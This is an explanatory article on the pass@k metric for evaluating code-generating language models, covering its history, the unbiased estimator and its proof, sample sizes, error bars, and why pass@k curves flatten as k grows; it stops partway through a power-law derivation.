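# Pass@k for code generation: what it measures, why it flattens, and what it says about output stability

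## What does pass@k measure?

Pass@k is a standard measure of how well a language model writes programs. For a single problem, it is the probability that at least one of k programs generated by the model passes the problem's tests. For a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems, it is the average of these probabilities. A pass@1 of 60% means that the model's single attempts succeed 60% of the time, averaged over the benchmark. A pass@10 of 80% means that, given ten attempts at each problem, the model is expected to produce at least one passing program for 80% of them. Developers use pass@1 to measure how often a single attempt succeeds, and larger values of k to see how much repeated attempts help.

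### One prompt, many programs

The k is there because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. A language model generates text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or a symbol. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything generated so far, then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Beyond Pass@k*, 2026). The lower the temperature setting, the more the draw favors the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), which in principle gives the same program on every run. At any higher temperature, two runs of the same prompt can give programs that differ in a variable name or in the whole algorithm. Each complete program is called a sample.

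*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes the full text of some samples from Codex, a model OpenAI trained on public code from GitHub. The samples were generated at temperature 0.8. One prompt gave the first line of a Python function for recognising prime numbers, a one-sentence description and seven worked examples, including one showing that 1 is not prime. Three of the eight samples were correct, each using a different method: one tried every possible divisor, one tried odd divisors up to the square root, and one used a faster rule that advances in steps of six. Three of the five failures were identical and wrongly counted 1 as prime. A fourth made the same mistake in longer code, and the fifth contained only a note to implement the function.

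A sample counts as correct only if it passes all of its unit tests, which are short pieces of code that call the function with a known input and compare the result with the expected one. There is no partial credit. In a small pilot, Jiang and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once on each of five tasks from real software projects. On average its changes passed 80% of the hidden tests, but it fully solved only one of the five tasks. Five tasks are far too few to rate an agent, but they show that the share of tests passed can be much higher than the share of tasks solved.

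If the model, prompt and settings stay fixed, each problem has a success probability p, which is the chance that a single sample passes all of that problem's tests. For the prime-number problem, three of the eight samples pass, which suggests that p is around 0.4, though eight samples are too few for a precise estimate. It is one of eight problems that Chen and colleagues chose at random, showing eight samples for each, or 64 programs in all. Results vary widely between the problems. Eleven of the 64 programs pass (17%), while five of the eight problems have at least one passing program (63%), and no problem has more than three. The two percentages are crude estimates of pass@1 and pass@8 from the same programs.

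### From p to pass@k

The formula takes one step. If a sample fails with probability $1-p$, and the samples are independent, then all k of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one passes is whatever remains:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If each sample for a problem has a probability p = 0.2 of passing, the chance of at least one pass is 36% with two samples, 67% with five, and 89% with ten. The chance rises only because there are more samples. The model is no better at the problem, since each sample is still 20% likely to pass.

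Independence here means that each sample starts from the same prompt, without access to earlier samples or their test results. If an agent runs its own program, reads the error message and fixes the bug, all of that counts as one sample. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) likewise count one complete run as one trial, including every step before the agent submits its final code.

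For a benchmark, one computes the formula for each problem and then averages the results. (Nobody knows the true p of any problem, so in practice evaluators estimate pass@k from a limited number of samples.) At k = 1 the formula reduces to p itself, so pass@1 is just the average success probability. The order of the two operations matters for any larger k, because the average can conceal enormous differences between problems. Chen and colleagues gave three example problems for which Codex had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Treating the three as a miniature benchmark and applying the formula gives:

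| Problem | p | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every number in a list | 0.9 | 90% | ~100% | ~100% |
| Add up the odd numbers that stand in even positions | 0.17 | 17% | 84% | ~100% |
| Decode a text in which each group of three characters has been rotated | 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Average (pass@k) | | 36% | 63% | 80% |

Codex's success rate on each of the three problems is far from the 36% average. It nearly always solves the first, and on the third it needs about 200 attempts for each success. A second benchmark of three problems that all have p = 0.36 would have the same pass@1, but its pass@10 would be 99% instead of 63%. So two models with equal pass@1 can differ widely at k = 10, depending on whether their failures are spread evenly or concentrated on a few problems that they almost never solve. Anyone who puts the benchmark's average p into the formula,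 instead of applying the formula to each problem and averaging the results, will get 99% for the first benchmark when the correct figure is 63%.

### Where the measure came from

Before it became the norm to score generated code by running it, much of the work compared the program's text with a reference solution. The comparison was either an exact match or a similarity score such as BLEU, a machine translation metric that counts the short word sequences two texts share. But the same program can be written in many ways. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "if (b)" and "if (b == true)", which do the same thing when b is a true-or-false value, although an exact match rejects one of them.

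Kulal and colleagues therefore ran the programs. Their system translated pseudocode, a line-by-line description in plain English, into C++. It produced up to 100 candidate translations for each line and searched through combinations of them, starting with the most probable, until a program passed a set of public tests or the system reached its trial limit. The score was the share of programs for which the system found an accepted solution within a given number of trials. It succeeded on 25.6% of programs using only the top translation of each line, and on 44.7% with 100 trials. On the harder of the two test sets, which held problems absent from training, the same system succeeded on 17.8% with no search, 28.4% with ten trials and 34.2% with a hundred, according to a results table in *Graph-based, Self-Supervised Program Repair from Diagnostic Feedback* (2020).

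Chen and colleagues credit *SPoC* as the source of pass@k, though the name does not appear in it. *SPoC* does count a problem as solved if any of several tries works, but its measure is not quite the modern one. Its trials followed a ranked list and were not independent draws, so the formula above does not apply to them. The system also had to commit to a single final program, which was then run on hidden tests not used in the search.

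The version that stuck arrived in 2021 with Codex and with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems with 7.7 unit tests each on average. Each problem supplies the opening line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model has to write the rest. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, where solutions to published programming exercises are easy to find. Their table of results includes these models, with GPT-J, an open model from outside OpenAI, for comparison:

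| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 300 million parameters | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

The abstract gives 70.2% for the largest Codex at 100 samples, slightly below the figure in the table. The small Codex has a fortieth of the large one's parameters, but it scores higher with 100 samples than the large one does with a single sample. A pass@k score depends on both the model and the number of samples, so comparing scores at different k mixes the two effects.

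Around the same time, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) independently reported much the same two measures in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, without using the name pass@k. They drew 80 samples for each problem in a new benchmark of short Python tasks. With three worked examples in the prompt, their largest model solved 58.4% of the problems with at least one sample, but only 16.8% of all samples were correct. They thought the share of problems solved was the natural notion of correctness, and the share of correct samples gave a sense of "overall reliability". Many of the solved problems had only one or two passing samples out of 80.

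Both teams also checked whether text similarity would have done the job, and it would not. Austin and colleagues found little correlation between a problem's average BLEU score and the share of samples that solved it; renaming the variables is enough to lower the score of a perfectly good program. Chen and colleagues plotted BLEU scores for correct and incorrect Codex samples and found that the two distributions overlapped heavily. The error runs in the other direction too. A prime-number function that lacks only the line excluding 1 is almost the same text as a correct one, and it is wrong. Chen and colleagues had a more practical argument as well, which I find the most persuasive of the lot

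Programmers judge new code largely by whether it passes tests. Researchers still use text similarity as a secondary measure. For example, *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) uses pass@k as the main measure of correctness and reports similarity scores alongside it.

Some models now solve nearly all of HumanEval. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a collection of benchmark scripts and results, lists a score of 97.6% for o3-mini-high. Researchers now also use pass@k on harder problems. In November 2026, Hamdi and colleagues used it on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a numerical method engineers use to compute how structures bend and break. When the models could not run their own code, the best of 15 had a pass@1 of 87.1%, and Claude Opus 5 had a pass@3 of 90.6%.

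### Who picks the passing program?

A pass@10 of 89% means that 89% of the time, at least one of ten generated programs works. A user who can't tell which one works may end up with a working program less often. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle who knows the unit tests in advance and always picks a passing sample if there is one. Hamdi and colleagues likewise caution that their pass@3 does not measure whether the model can tell which of its programs is correct.

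How much this matters depends on the use. Austin and colleagues pointed out that a user who has tests can use a script as the oracle, running the tests and discarding failures automatically. Chen and colleagues added that drawing many samples and keeping one that passes roughly imitates how programmers work, by trying and fixing. But they also described an autocomplete tool that shows the user one suggestion and has no tests to run. There, pass@k for large k is only an upper limit on what a method of choosing among the samples could achieve. Jiang and colleagues object to large k for agents because of cost. They argue that an engineer runs an agent once and needs it to work, rather than running it fifty times on one task and keeping the best result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly notes that the first try often matters most in coding, while a larger k suits tools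 for which one success among several proposals is enough.

### Three levels of stability

Someone who relies on a single run of a model wants to know how much the next run might differ. Repeated samples can agree in outcome, behaviour or text. They agree in outcome if they all pass or all fail, which is called outcome consistency. They agree in behaviour if they return the same results for the same inputs, including inputs that no test covers, and in text if they match character for character. Samples with identical text normally behave identically, and samples that behave identically get the same test outcome, but samples can get the same outcome without behaving identically, or behave identically without having the same text. Among the prime-number samples, the three correct programs agree in outcome but share hardly a line of text. The short failing program and the longer version of it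 have different text but return the same answer for every positive integer, and both are wrong about 1. The program that contains only a note also fails, but it behaves differently from both because it returns nothing. Pass@k uses only the pass-or-fail results, so differences in text, and differences in behaviour that the tests miss, don't affect it. It also counts only whether at least one of the k samples passed, so when k is 10, a problem with one passing sample counts the same as a problem with ten.

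## How is pass@k estimated from a limited number of samples?

The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to generate k samples for each problem and report the share of problems with at least one pass. The result is right on average, but Chen and colleagues avoided this method because it is noisy. Each problem contributes either 0 or 1 to the score, whatever its true pass@k. For a problem with p = 0.2, pass@5 is 67%, so five samples give a score of 1 about two times in three and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation of that score (roughly, its typical distance from the average) is 47 percentage points. These errors partly cancel over a whole benchmark, but the method still wastes information because it ignores how many samples passed.

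### The estimator

The remedy is to generate more than k samples and reuse them. Let n be the number of samples for a problem and c the number that pass. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick a group of k samples out of the n, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of those groups contain only failures. The estimate of pass@k is the share of groups with at least one pass:

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

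Evaluators compute this estimate for each problem and then average over the benchmark. If three of ten samples pass and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five, and 21 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the evaluation equals the true pass@k. Any k of the samples are independent draws from the model, so they all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The estimator averages over many such groups. Their overlap affects how much the estimate varies, but not its expected value, because each group has the same expected value.

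Chen and colleagues prove it by direct calculation. The number of passes follows a binomial distribution. Writing q for 1 − p, the chance that a sample fails, the probability of exactly m passes is $\binom{n}{m}p^m q^{n-m}$. The expected share of all-failure groups is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{m=0}^{n-k}\binom{n}{m}\binom{n-m}{k}\,p^m q^{n-m}$$

The sum stops at n − k because any more passes would leave fewer than k failures, and then no group could consist of failures alone. The next step simplifies the three binomial coefficients. Choosing m samples as the passes and then k of the remaining failures produces the same arrangements as choosing the k failures first and then m passes from the other n − k samples. Hence $\binom{n}{m}\binom{n-m}{k}=\binom{n}{k}\binom{n-k}{m}$, and dividing by $\binom{n}{k}$ leaves only $\binom{n-k}{m}$. Taking $q^k$ outside the sum gives

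$$q^k\sum_{m=0}^{n-k}\binom{n-k}{m}\,p^m q^{(n-k)-m}=q^k$$

The remaining sum equals 1, because it adds up the probabilities of every possible number of passes among n − k samples. Subtracting the result from 1 gives $1-(1-p)^k$, which is pass@k.

Computing the binomial coefficients directly is awkward, because they become enormous: $\binom{200}{100}$ is about 9 × 10⁵⁸. The code that Chen and colleagues published cancels the common factors first, which leaves a product of c terms between 0 and 1:

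$$\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}=\prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{i}\right)$$

In the example above, i takes the values 8, 9 and 10, and the product is 3/8 × 4/9 × 1/2 = 1/12, the same as 21/252. If fewer than k samples failed, the code skips the product and returns 1, since every group of k must then include a pass.

### The shortcut that comes out too low

It is tempting to estimate p by c/n and put the result straight into the formula for pass@k, which gives $1-(1-c/n)^k$. For three passes in ten samples and k = 5, the shortcut gives 0.832 instead of 0.917. If p really is 0.3, then 0.832 is exactly right and the unbiased estimator is too high. But three passes is only one possible outcome. Another run of the same evaluation could easily produce two passes, or four, and the two methods respond differently:

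| Passes out of 10 | Probability if p = 0.3 | Unbiased estimator | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.996 | 0.969 |
| 6 or more | 5% | 1 | 0.990 or more |
| Average over all outcomes | | 0.832 | 0.760 |

The shortcut's estimate is too low on average because $(1-x)^k$ is a convex function of x when k is greater than 1, so it drops steeply at first and then levels off. Underestimating p therefore raises the failure term by more than an equally large overestimate lowers it. In the table, going from three passes to two lowers the shortcut's estimate by 16 points, while going from three to four raises it by only 9. Random errors in c/n therefore don't cancel, which makes the failure term too large on average and the estimate of pass@k too small.

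Chen and colleagues interpret the shortcut as drawing k samples with replacement from the n already generated. The same failing program can then be drawn more than once, whereas a fresh sample from the model would have its own chance of passing. The bias shrinks slowly as n grows. With p = 0.3 and k = 5, the shortcut averages 0.760 with 10 samples, 0.803 with 25 and 0.818 with 50, all below the true value of 0.832. A team using it could raise its reported score by generating more samples from the same model.

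### How many samples are enough?

The number of samples, n, must be at least k, because you can't pick a group of 20 from ten samples. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that every unbiased estimate of pass@k has this requirement. Whatever value an evaluator assigns to each possible c, the expected value is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, because the binomial probabilities are polynomials of degree n. The true pass@k, $1-(1-p)^k$, has degree k, so the two can't agree for every p when k is larger than n.

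Adding problems doesn't generally help either. Singh and Singh (2026) show in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that, even with unlimited problems, the results from n samples per problem can fit different values of pass@k for k greater than n. Forecasts for larger k, such as those from the beta-binomial method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), therefore depend on an assumption about how p varies across problems.

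Estimates are also noisy when k is close to n. At k = n there is only one group, so the estimate for each problem is again either 0 or 1. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derived the exact variance for a single problem:

$$\sum_{r=1}^{k}w_r\left[(1-p)^{2k-r}-(1-p)^{2k}\right],\qquad w_r=\binom{k}{r}\binom{n-k}{k-r}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

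The weight $w_r$ is the probability that two randomly picked groups of k have exactly r samples in common. Two such groups contain 2k − r different samples, which all fail with probability $(1-p)^{2k-r}$. Groups with no sample in common would both fail with the smaller probability $(1-p)^{2k}$, and the difference measures how much the groups' information overlaps. For p = 0.2 and k = 5, the standard deviation of the pass@k estimate is 47 points with five samples, 29 with ten and 19 with twenty. Splitting the ten samples into two separate batches of five and averaging the two scores would give 33 points, so regrouping the same samples reduces the standard deviation, as does adding more samples.

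*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends drawing n = 2k to 4k samples per problem, based on worst-case margins of error for its own benchmarks. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples per problem for k up to 100, which is the low end of that range at k = 100. Whether 2k is enough depends on the number of problems. If every problem had p = 0.2, estimating pass@5 from ten samples per problem would give a standard error of 2.3 percentage points on HumanEval's 164 problems, but 5.3 points on a benchmark of 30.

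Estimates for rarely solved problems can be misleading, because the estimator returns 0 for every k when c = 0. On the text-decoding problem that Codex solved with p = 0.005, the true pass@100 is 39%, yet an evaluation with 200 samples would find no passing program 37% of the time. The estimator is still unbiased because other evaluations overestimate pass@100, with a single pass in 200 already giving 50%. After 200 failures, an evaluator can rule out only values of p above about 1.5% with 95% confidence, so the true pass@100 could still be as high as 78%. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the usual error bar doesn't show this uncertainty, because substituting c/n for p in the variance formula gives an error of exactly zero when no samples pass or when all of them do.

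### Unit tests are not samples

The proof also requires each of the n samples to be an independent attempt at the whole problem. Jiang and colleagues describe a misuse in which n is the number of unit tests for one submitted program and c is the number of tests it passes. They compare a program that passes four of ten tests with a program that passes two of five. Both pass 40% of their tests, so both count as failures. Entering the test counts into the estimator with k = 5 gives

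$$1-\frac{\binom{6}{5}}{\binom{10}{5}}=1-\frac{6}{252}=0.976 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\frac{\binom{3}{5}}{\binom{5}{5}}=1-0=1.000$$

The second program gets a perfect score because it has only three failing tests, too few to fill a group of five. It scores higher than the first only because its test suite is shorter. Correctly counted, each program is one sample with no passes (n = 1, c = 0), which gives an estimated pass@1 of 0 and no estimate of pass@5. Tests of the same program also aren't independent attempts, since one bug can make several of them fail together.

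Jiang and colleagues report that the misuse inflates scores by 0.85 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. They got those figures from synthetic data, in which three simulated agents each ran ten tasks eight times. They attribute the error to current practice in general, but they demonstrate it in their own framework, CodeBench. Their arithmetic is right wherever someone makes this mistake, but how many published scores it affects is an open question.

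Their proposed replacement, "reliability@k", is pass@k used correctly: the same estimator, with n as the number of independent runs and c as the number of fully successful ones. They describe it as the probability that a single deliberate attempt succeeds, which is true only at k = 1. For larger k, it estimates the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which can be very generous. In a separate test with real models, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o had a reliability@5 of 1.000 on ten problems with eight runs each. With eight runs, any problem with four or more passes gets the full score because fewer than five runs failed, so an agent that failed half of its runs on every problem would also score 1.000.

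### Error bars

An unbiased score can still be far from the true value in any one evaluation. The standard error is the standard deviation of the score over hypothetical repetitions of the evaluation, and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The standard error depends on what would change between repetitions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's problems as a random selection from a much larger pool, so a repetition would have new problems as well as new samples. Someone interested only in the existing problems would keep them and redraw the samples.

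Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems with one sample each, a pass@1 of 0.6, and an average p(1 − p) of 0.04. If the problems are new each time, a sample for a randomly chosen problem passes with probability 0.6. Its score of 0 or 1 then has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Averaging 100 independent scores divides the variance by 100, and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.24/100}=0.049$$

or 4.9 points. If the problems stay the same, each score varies only around that problem's own p, with variance p(1 − p). These variances average 0.04, so the standard error between reruns is

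$$\sqrt{0.04/100}=0.020$$

or 2.0 points. The 4.9 points already include this rerun noise. The total variance of 0.24 is the sum of the average rerun variance, 0.04, and the variance of p between problems, 0.20. Generating ten samples per problem instead of one would cut the rerun part to 0.004, but would lower the overall standard error only from 4.9 to 4.5 points. The gain is larger when p is often near the middle of its range. In Miller's example, with p spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second sample per problem cuts the total variance by a third, and unlimited samples would cut it by two thirds.

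Evaluators sometimes report only the rerun noise, which leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and always give the same answers. Reruns show no variation, but each score would typically shift by about five on a fresh set of 100 questions, so a lead of two is weak evidence that the second model is better. Comparing the total scores of a few runs is a poor way to estimate even the rerun noise. It is better to calculate the variance separately for each question and average the results. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions with five runs each, this produced estimates with about 500 times less variance.

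The opposite mistake is to treat every run as a new problem. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Counting the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, when the correct figure for performance on new tasks was 7.3. One can avoid this at any k by dividing the standard deviation of the per-problem pass@k estimates by the square root of the number of problems.

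Comparing two models on the same problems is more precise than their separate error bars suggest, because the same problems tend to be hard for both. In Wang's example, two models score around 50% on HumanEval. If their scores are treated as unrelated, a difference has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing them problem by problem lowers the threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many samples per problem as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Much of the variation between problems cancels in the comparison, so rerun noise makes up a larger share of what remains. Extra samples therefore help much more in comparing models than in estimating a single model's score.

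Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce rerun noise, even if doing so takes less compute. For example, if the probability of answering true-or-false questions correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1, greedy decoding turns every probability above one half into 1 and every probability below it into 0. This removes rerun noise but triples the variance between questions, so a score from one answer per question is exactly as uncertain as before. Wang saw something similar in results on CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from reruns at temperature 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

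All of these formulas assume that the problems are independent, but problems from the same source may not be. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found this with GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. The standard deviation of pass@1 was 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points for 100 problems from ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, and with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time. Widening the interval, using results from a separate pilot set, largely corrected this for pass@1. For pass@16 with ten templates, the widened interval still contained the true score only 76% of the time. Code benchmarks can have the same problem, since SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from only 12 software projects, but Qiu found a much weaker effect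 there. Forty tasks from two projects gave a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for forty tasks picked at random.

### Intervals and Bayesian alternatives

The 1.96 rule depends on a normal approximation, which works badly on small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated evaluations with one answer per question. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The approximation breaks down completely at the extremes. If a model solves 20 out of 20 problems, the rule gives an interval of zero width at 100%. Bowyer et al. recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian method starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what one assumes about the success rate before seeing results, and updates it with the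 data. If the prior treats every success rate as equally likely, 20 out of 20 gives a 95% interval from 84% to 99.9%.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, go further and propose replacing pass@k altogether. They apply the same kind of prior to each problem's p. After c passes in n samples, the estimate of p is

$$\frac{c+1}{n+2}$$

and the model's score is the average over the problems. They also give an exact formula for the uncertainty, and advise against naming a winner when two models' intervals overlap. Models rank in exactly the same order as they do by the plain share of samples that pass, because the new score is just a rescaled version of it. What the method adds is the interval, which doesn't shrink to zero when every sample fails. But the interval covers only uncertainty about p on the existing problems, so it corresponds to the 2.0 points in the earlier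 example and leaves out the choice of problems.

Hariri and colleagues also found that their method needed fewer trials to produce a stable ranking of eleven models. On problems from two mathematics competitions, it needed an average of 44 and 27 trials per problem, compared with about 70 and 49 for the best pass@k variant. The comparison favours their method because the reference ranking used average accuracy over 80 trials, which is pass@1, and a ranking by pass@8 can differ from that without being wrong. The result is a good reason to use average accuracy to measure how often a single attempt succeeds, but it doesn't show that the standard estimator measures pass@8 badly. A Bayesian estimate of pass@1 also can't replace pass@8 for someone who plans to generate eight programs and test them all.

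Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, keep pass@k but estimate it by modelling the whole benchmark. They fit a flexible curve, a mixture of beta distributions, to the spread of p across problems. They then use that one fit to calculate pass@k and related scores for any k, with intervals, without running the language model again. They tested the method on mathematics and science questions with 80 recorded trials each. On a set of 30 competition problems with five trials each, the 95% intervals contained the 80-trial reference value for all 20 models, but they were 25 to 30 points wide. For the related scores they compared, the direct combinatorial estimators were more accurate whenever n was at least k. Tironi and colleagues recommend using the direct estimator in that range, and the fitted curve for intervals and for k greater than n.

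## Why does the score flatten as k grows?

Pass@k never falls as k grows, but each extra sample adds less than the one before it. This flattening follows from how pass@k is calculated, so it appears with every model and benchmark.

For a single problem with p = 0.2, the first sample solves it 20% of the time. The second sample matters only if the first one fails, which happens 80% of the time, so it adds 16 percentage points. The third adds 12.8 points and the fourth 10.2, each gain being 80% of the previous one. The chance that every sample so far has failed, $(1-p)^k$, shrinks by the same factor with each sample. It halves about every three samples when p = 0.2, and about every 69 when p = 0.01.

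### A benchmark uses up its easy problems first

Sample number k + 1 helps with a problem only if the first k samples fail and the new one passes, which has probability $p(1-p)^k$. The gain for a benchmark of N problems is the average of these probabilities:

$$\text{pass@}(k+1)-\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)^k$$

Every further sample multiplies each term by $1-p_i$, which is never more than 1. No term can grow, so the average can't grow either.

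The standard estimator has the same property. If an evaluator computes pass@1 to pass@n from one set of n samples, the estimated gains can't increase as k grows, whatever the results were. An evaluator can therefore learn about a model from how quickly the curve flattens and at what score, but not from the fact that it flattens. *SWE-Trail* (2026) reports diminishing gains from five independent attempts at each of a set of software issues, but it averages over every choice of k attempts, which guarantees that shape. Its more informative result is that even when all five attempts failed, they modified many of the same files, which suggests that a new attempt often repeats an old search.

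To see where the gains come from, consider an invented benchmark of 100 problems in four groups. The table gives the number of problems in each group that the model solves on average with k samples:

| Problems in group | p | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.9 | 36.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 26.8 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 12.7 | 20.0 |
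| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass@k | | 42.2% | 68.7% | 82.7% | 90.0% |

The easy problems make almost their full contribution to the score at k = 1. From there to k = 10, most of the gain comes from the problems with p = 0.2, and after that nearly all of it comes from the problems with p = 0.01.

The unsolved problems get harder on average as k grows, because easier problems tend to be solved first. After ten samples, about 31 problems remain: 3 with p = 0.2, 18 with p = 0.01 and the 10 with p = 0. The next sample has an average chance of 2.6% of solving each of these, compared with 42.2% for the first sample on the full benchmark. After 100 samples, about 17 problems remain, and the average chance is down to 0.4%.

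### Flat on one axis, rising on another

The same curve can look flat or still rising depending on the scale of the k axis. On a linear axis from 1 to 1,000, the curve reaches 82.7% by k = 100, a tenth of the way across, then gains only 7.3 points over the rest of the plot and looks almost flat. A logarithmic axis gives the same width to every tenfold increase in k. The gains over the three equal stretches are 26.5, 14.0 and 7.3 points, and the curve is clearly still rising at k = 1,000. The linear plot is better for deciding whether to draw one more sample, and the logarithmic plot for deciding whether to draw ten times as many. Beyond k = 1,000 this benchmark's curve is flat on both plots, because the only problems left are those with p = 0.

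When k is on a logarithmic axis, the slope at a given k also roughly reflects how many problems have a success probability p near 1/k. This is because the chance of having solved a problem does most of its rising around k = 1/p. With p = 0.01, for example, it goes from 10% to 90% between about 10 and 230 samples. If about as many problems have p near 1/10 as near 1/100 and near 1/1,000, the curve is close to a straight line from k = 10 to k = 1,000.

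A flat stretch means that few problems have p near 1/k there, and the curve can climb again at larger k. Suppose half of a benchmark's problems have p = 0.5 and the other half have p = 0.0001. Pass@k rises only from 50.0% at k = 10 to 50.5% at k = 100, but it reaches 54.8% at k = 1,000 and 81.6% at k = 10,000. The gain per sample never increases, and the last rise is large because it comes from 9,000 additional samples.

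### Ten thousand samples per problem

Few evaluations draw enough samples to measure pass@k at large k. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 independent samples per problem and measured what they called coverage, which for code is the same as pass@k. Their coding benchmarks were CodeContests, which contains competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite, which contains real bug reports and requests from GitHub projects. They also tested mathematics problems and formal proofs.

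On CodeContests, the small open model Gemma-2B scored 0.02% with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. The score rose more than 300-fold but still flattened, since the first sample added 0.02 percentage points and the later ones added an average of 0.0007 each.

On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, using a tool for navigating and editing code, solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts solved 29.6%, so the second to fifth attempts added about 3.4 points each on average, and the remaining 245 added about 0.1 points each. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model also cost less than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same tool, and solved more issues. The five DeepSeek attempts cost \$10.80 for the whole benchmark, while the single GPT-4o attempt cost \$39 and solved 24.0%, and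 the single Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt cost \$51 and solved 26.7%.

The exception was Pythia, a family of open models. All eight Pythia models scored zero on CodeContests, even with 10,000 samples per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. Repeated sampling didn't help when p was this close to zero on every problem, but it raised Pythia-160M's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, from 0.27% to 57%.

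Models from the same family tended to produce S-shaped curves of similar steepness on a logarithmic axis, shifted sideways from one another. This would happen if a larger model's p were the same multiple of a smaller model's p on every hard problem. When p is small, pass@k for a problem is close to $1-e^{-kp}$, which depends only on the product of k and p. If the larger model's p is ten times as high, its pass@10 equals the smaller model's pass@100, and its whole curve sits a factor of ten to the left.

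Brown and colleagues also looked for a formula for the curve. Writing c for coverage, they fitted

$$c\approx\exp(ak^b)$$

where a and b are constants chosen separately for each model and benchmark. Both are negative when coverage rises towards 100%. The formula followed many of the curves well, but some poorly, most strikingly those for MiniF2F-MATH, a set of mathematics problems written for a proof checker. Brown and colleagues say themselves that these fits are less exact than the better-known scaling laws for training.

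A good fit over the measured range is also weak evidence about what happens beyond it. Fitting this formula to the invented benchmark's four scores gives a = −0.81 and b = −0.30, which matches every score to within 2.5 points. But the fitted formula predicts about 95% at k = 10,000 and 98% at k = 100,000, although the true score can never exceed 90%. When b is negative, the formula always approaches 100% as k grows, so it cannot represent problems with p = 0.

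### How geometric decay adds up to a power law

Taking logarithms turns the fitted formula into $-\log c\approx -ak^b$. When c is high, −log c is almost the same as the failure rate, 1 − c. The formula therefore makes the failure rate a power law in k, meaning that ten times as many samples always divide it by the same number. Yet on any single problem, the failure rate shrinks geometrically, which is far faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines this mismatch using records of Pythia models attempting 128 MATH problems. The average failure rate followed a power law even though the rate on each problem fell geometrically.

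The explanation lies in the problems with tiny p. After k samples, most of the unsolved problems have p around 1/k or less, since the model has probably solved the rest. How quickly the average failure rate falls therefore depends on how many problems lie that close to zero. Let f(p) be the density of success probabilities across the benchmark. The theorem states that if, near zero,

$$f(p)\approx C\,p^{\,b-1}$$

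for some positive constants C and b, then for large k

$$-\log(\text{pass@}k)\approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

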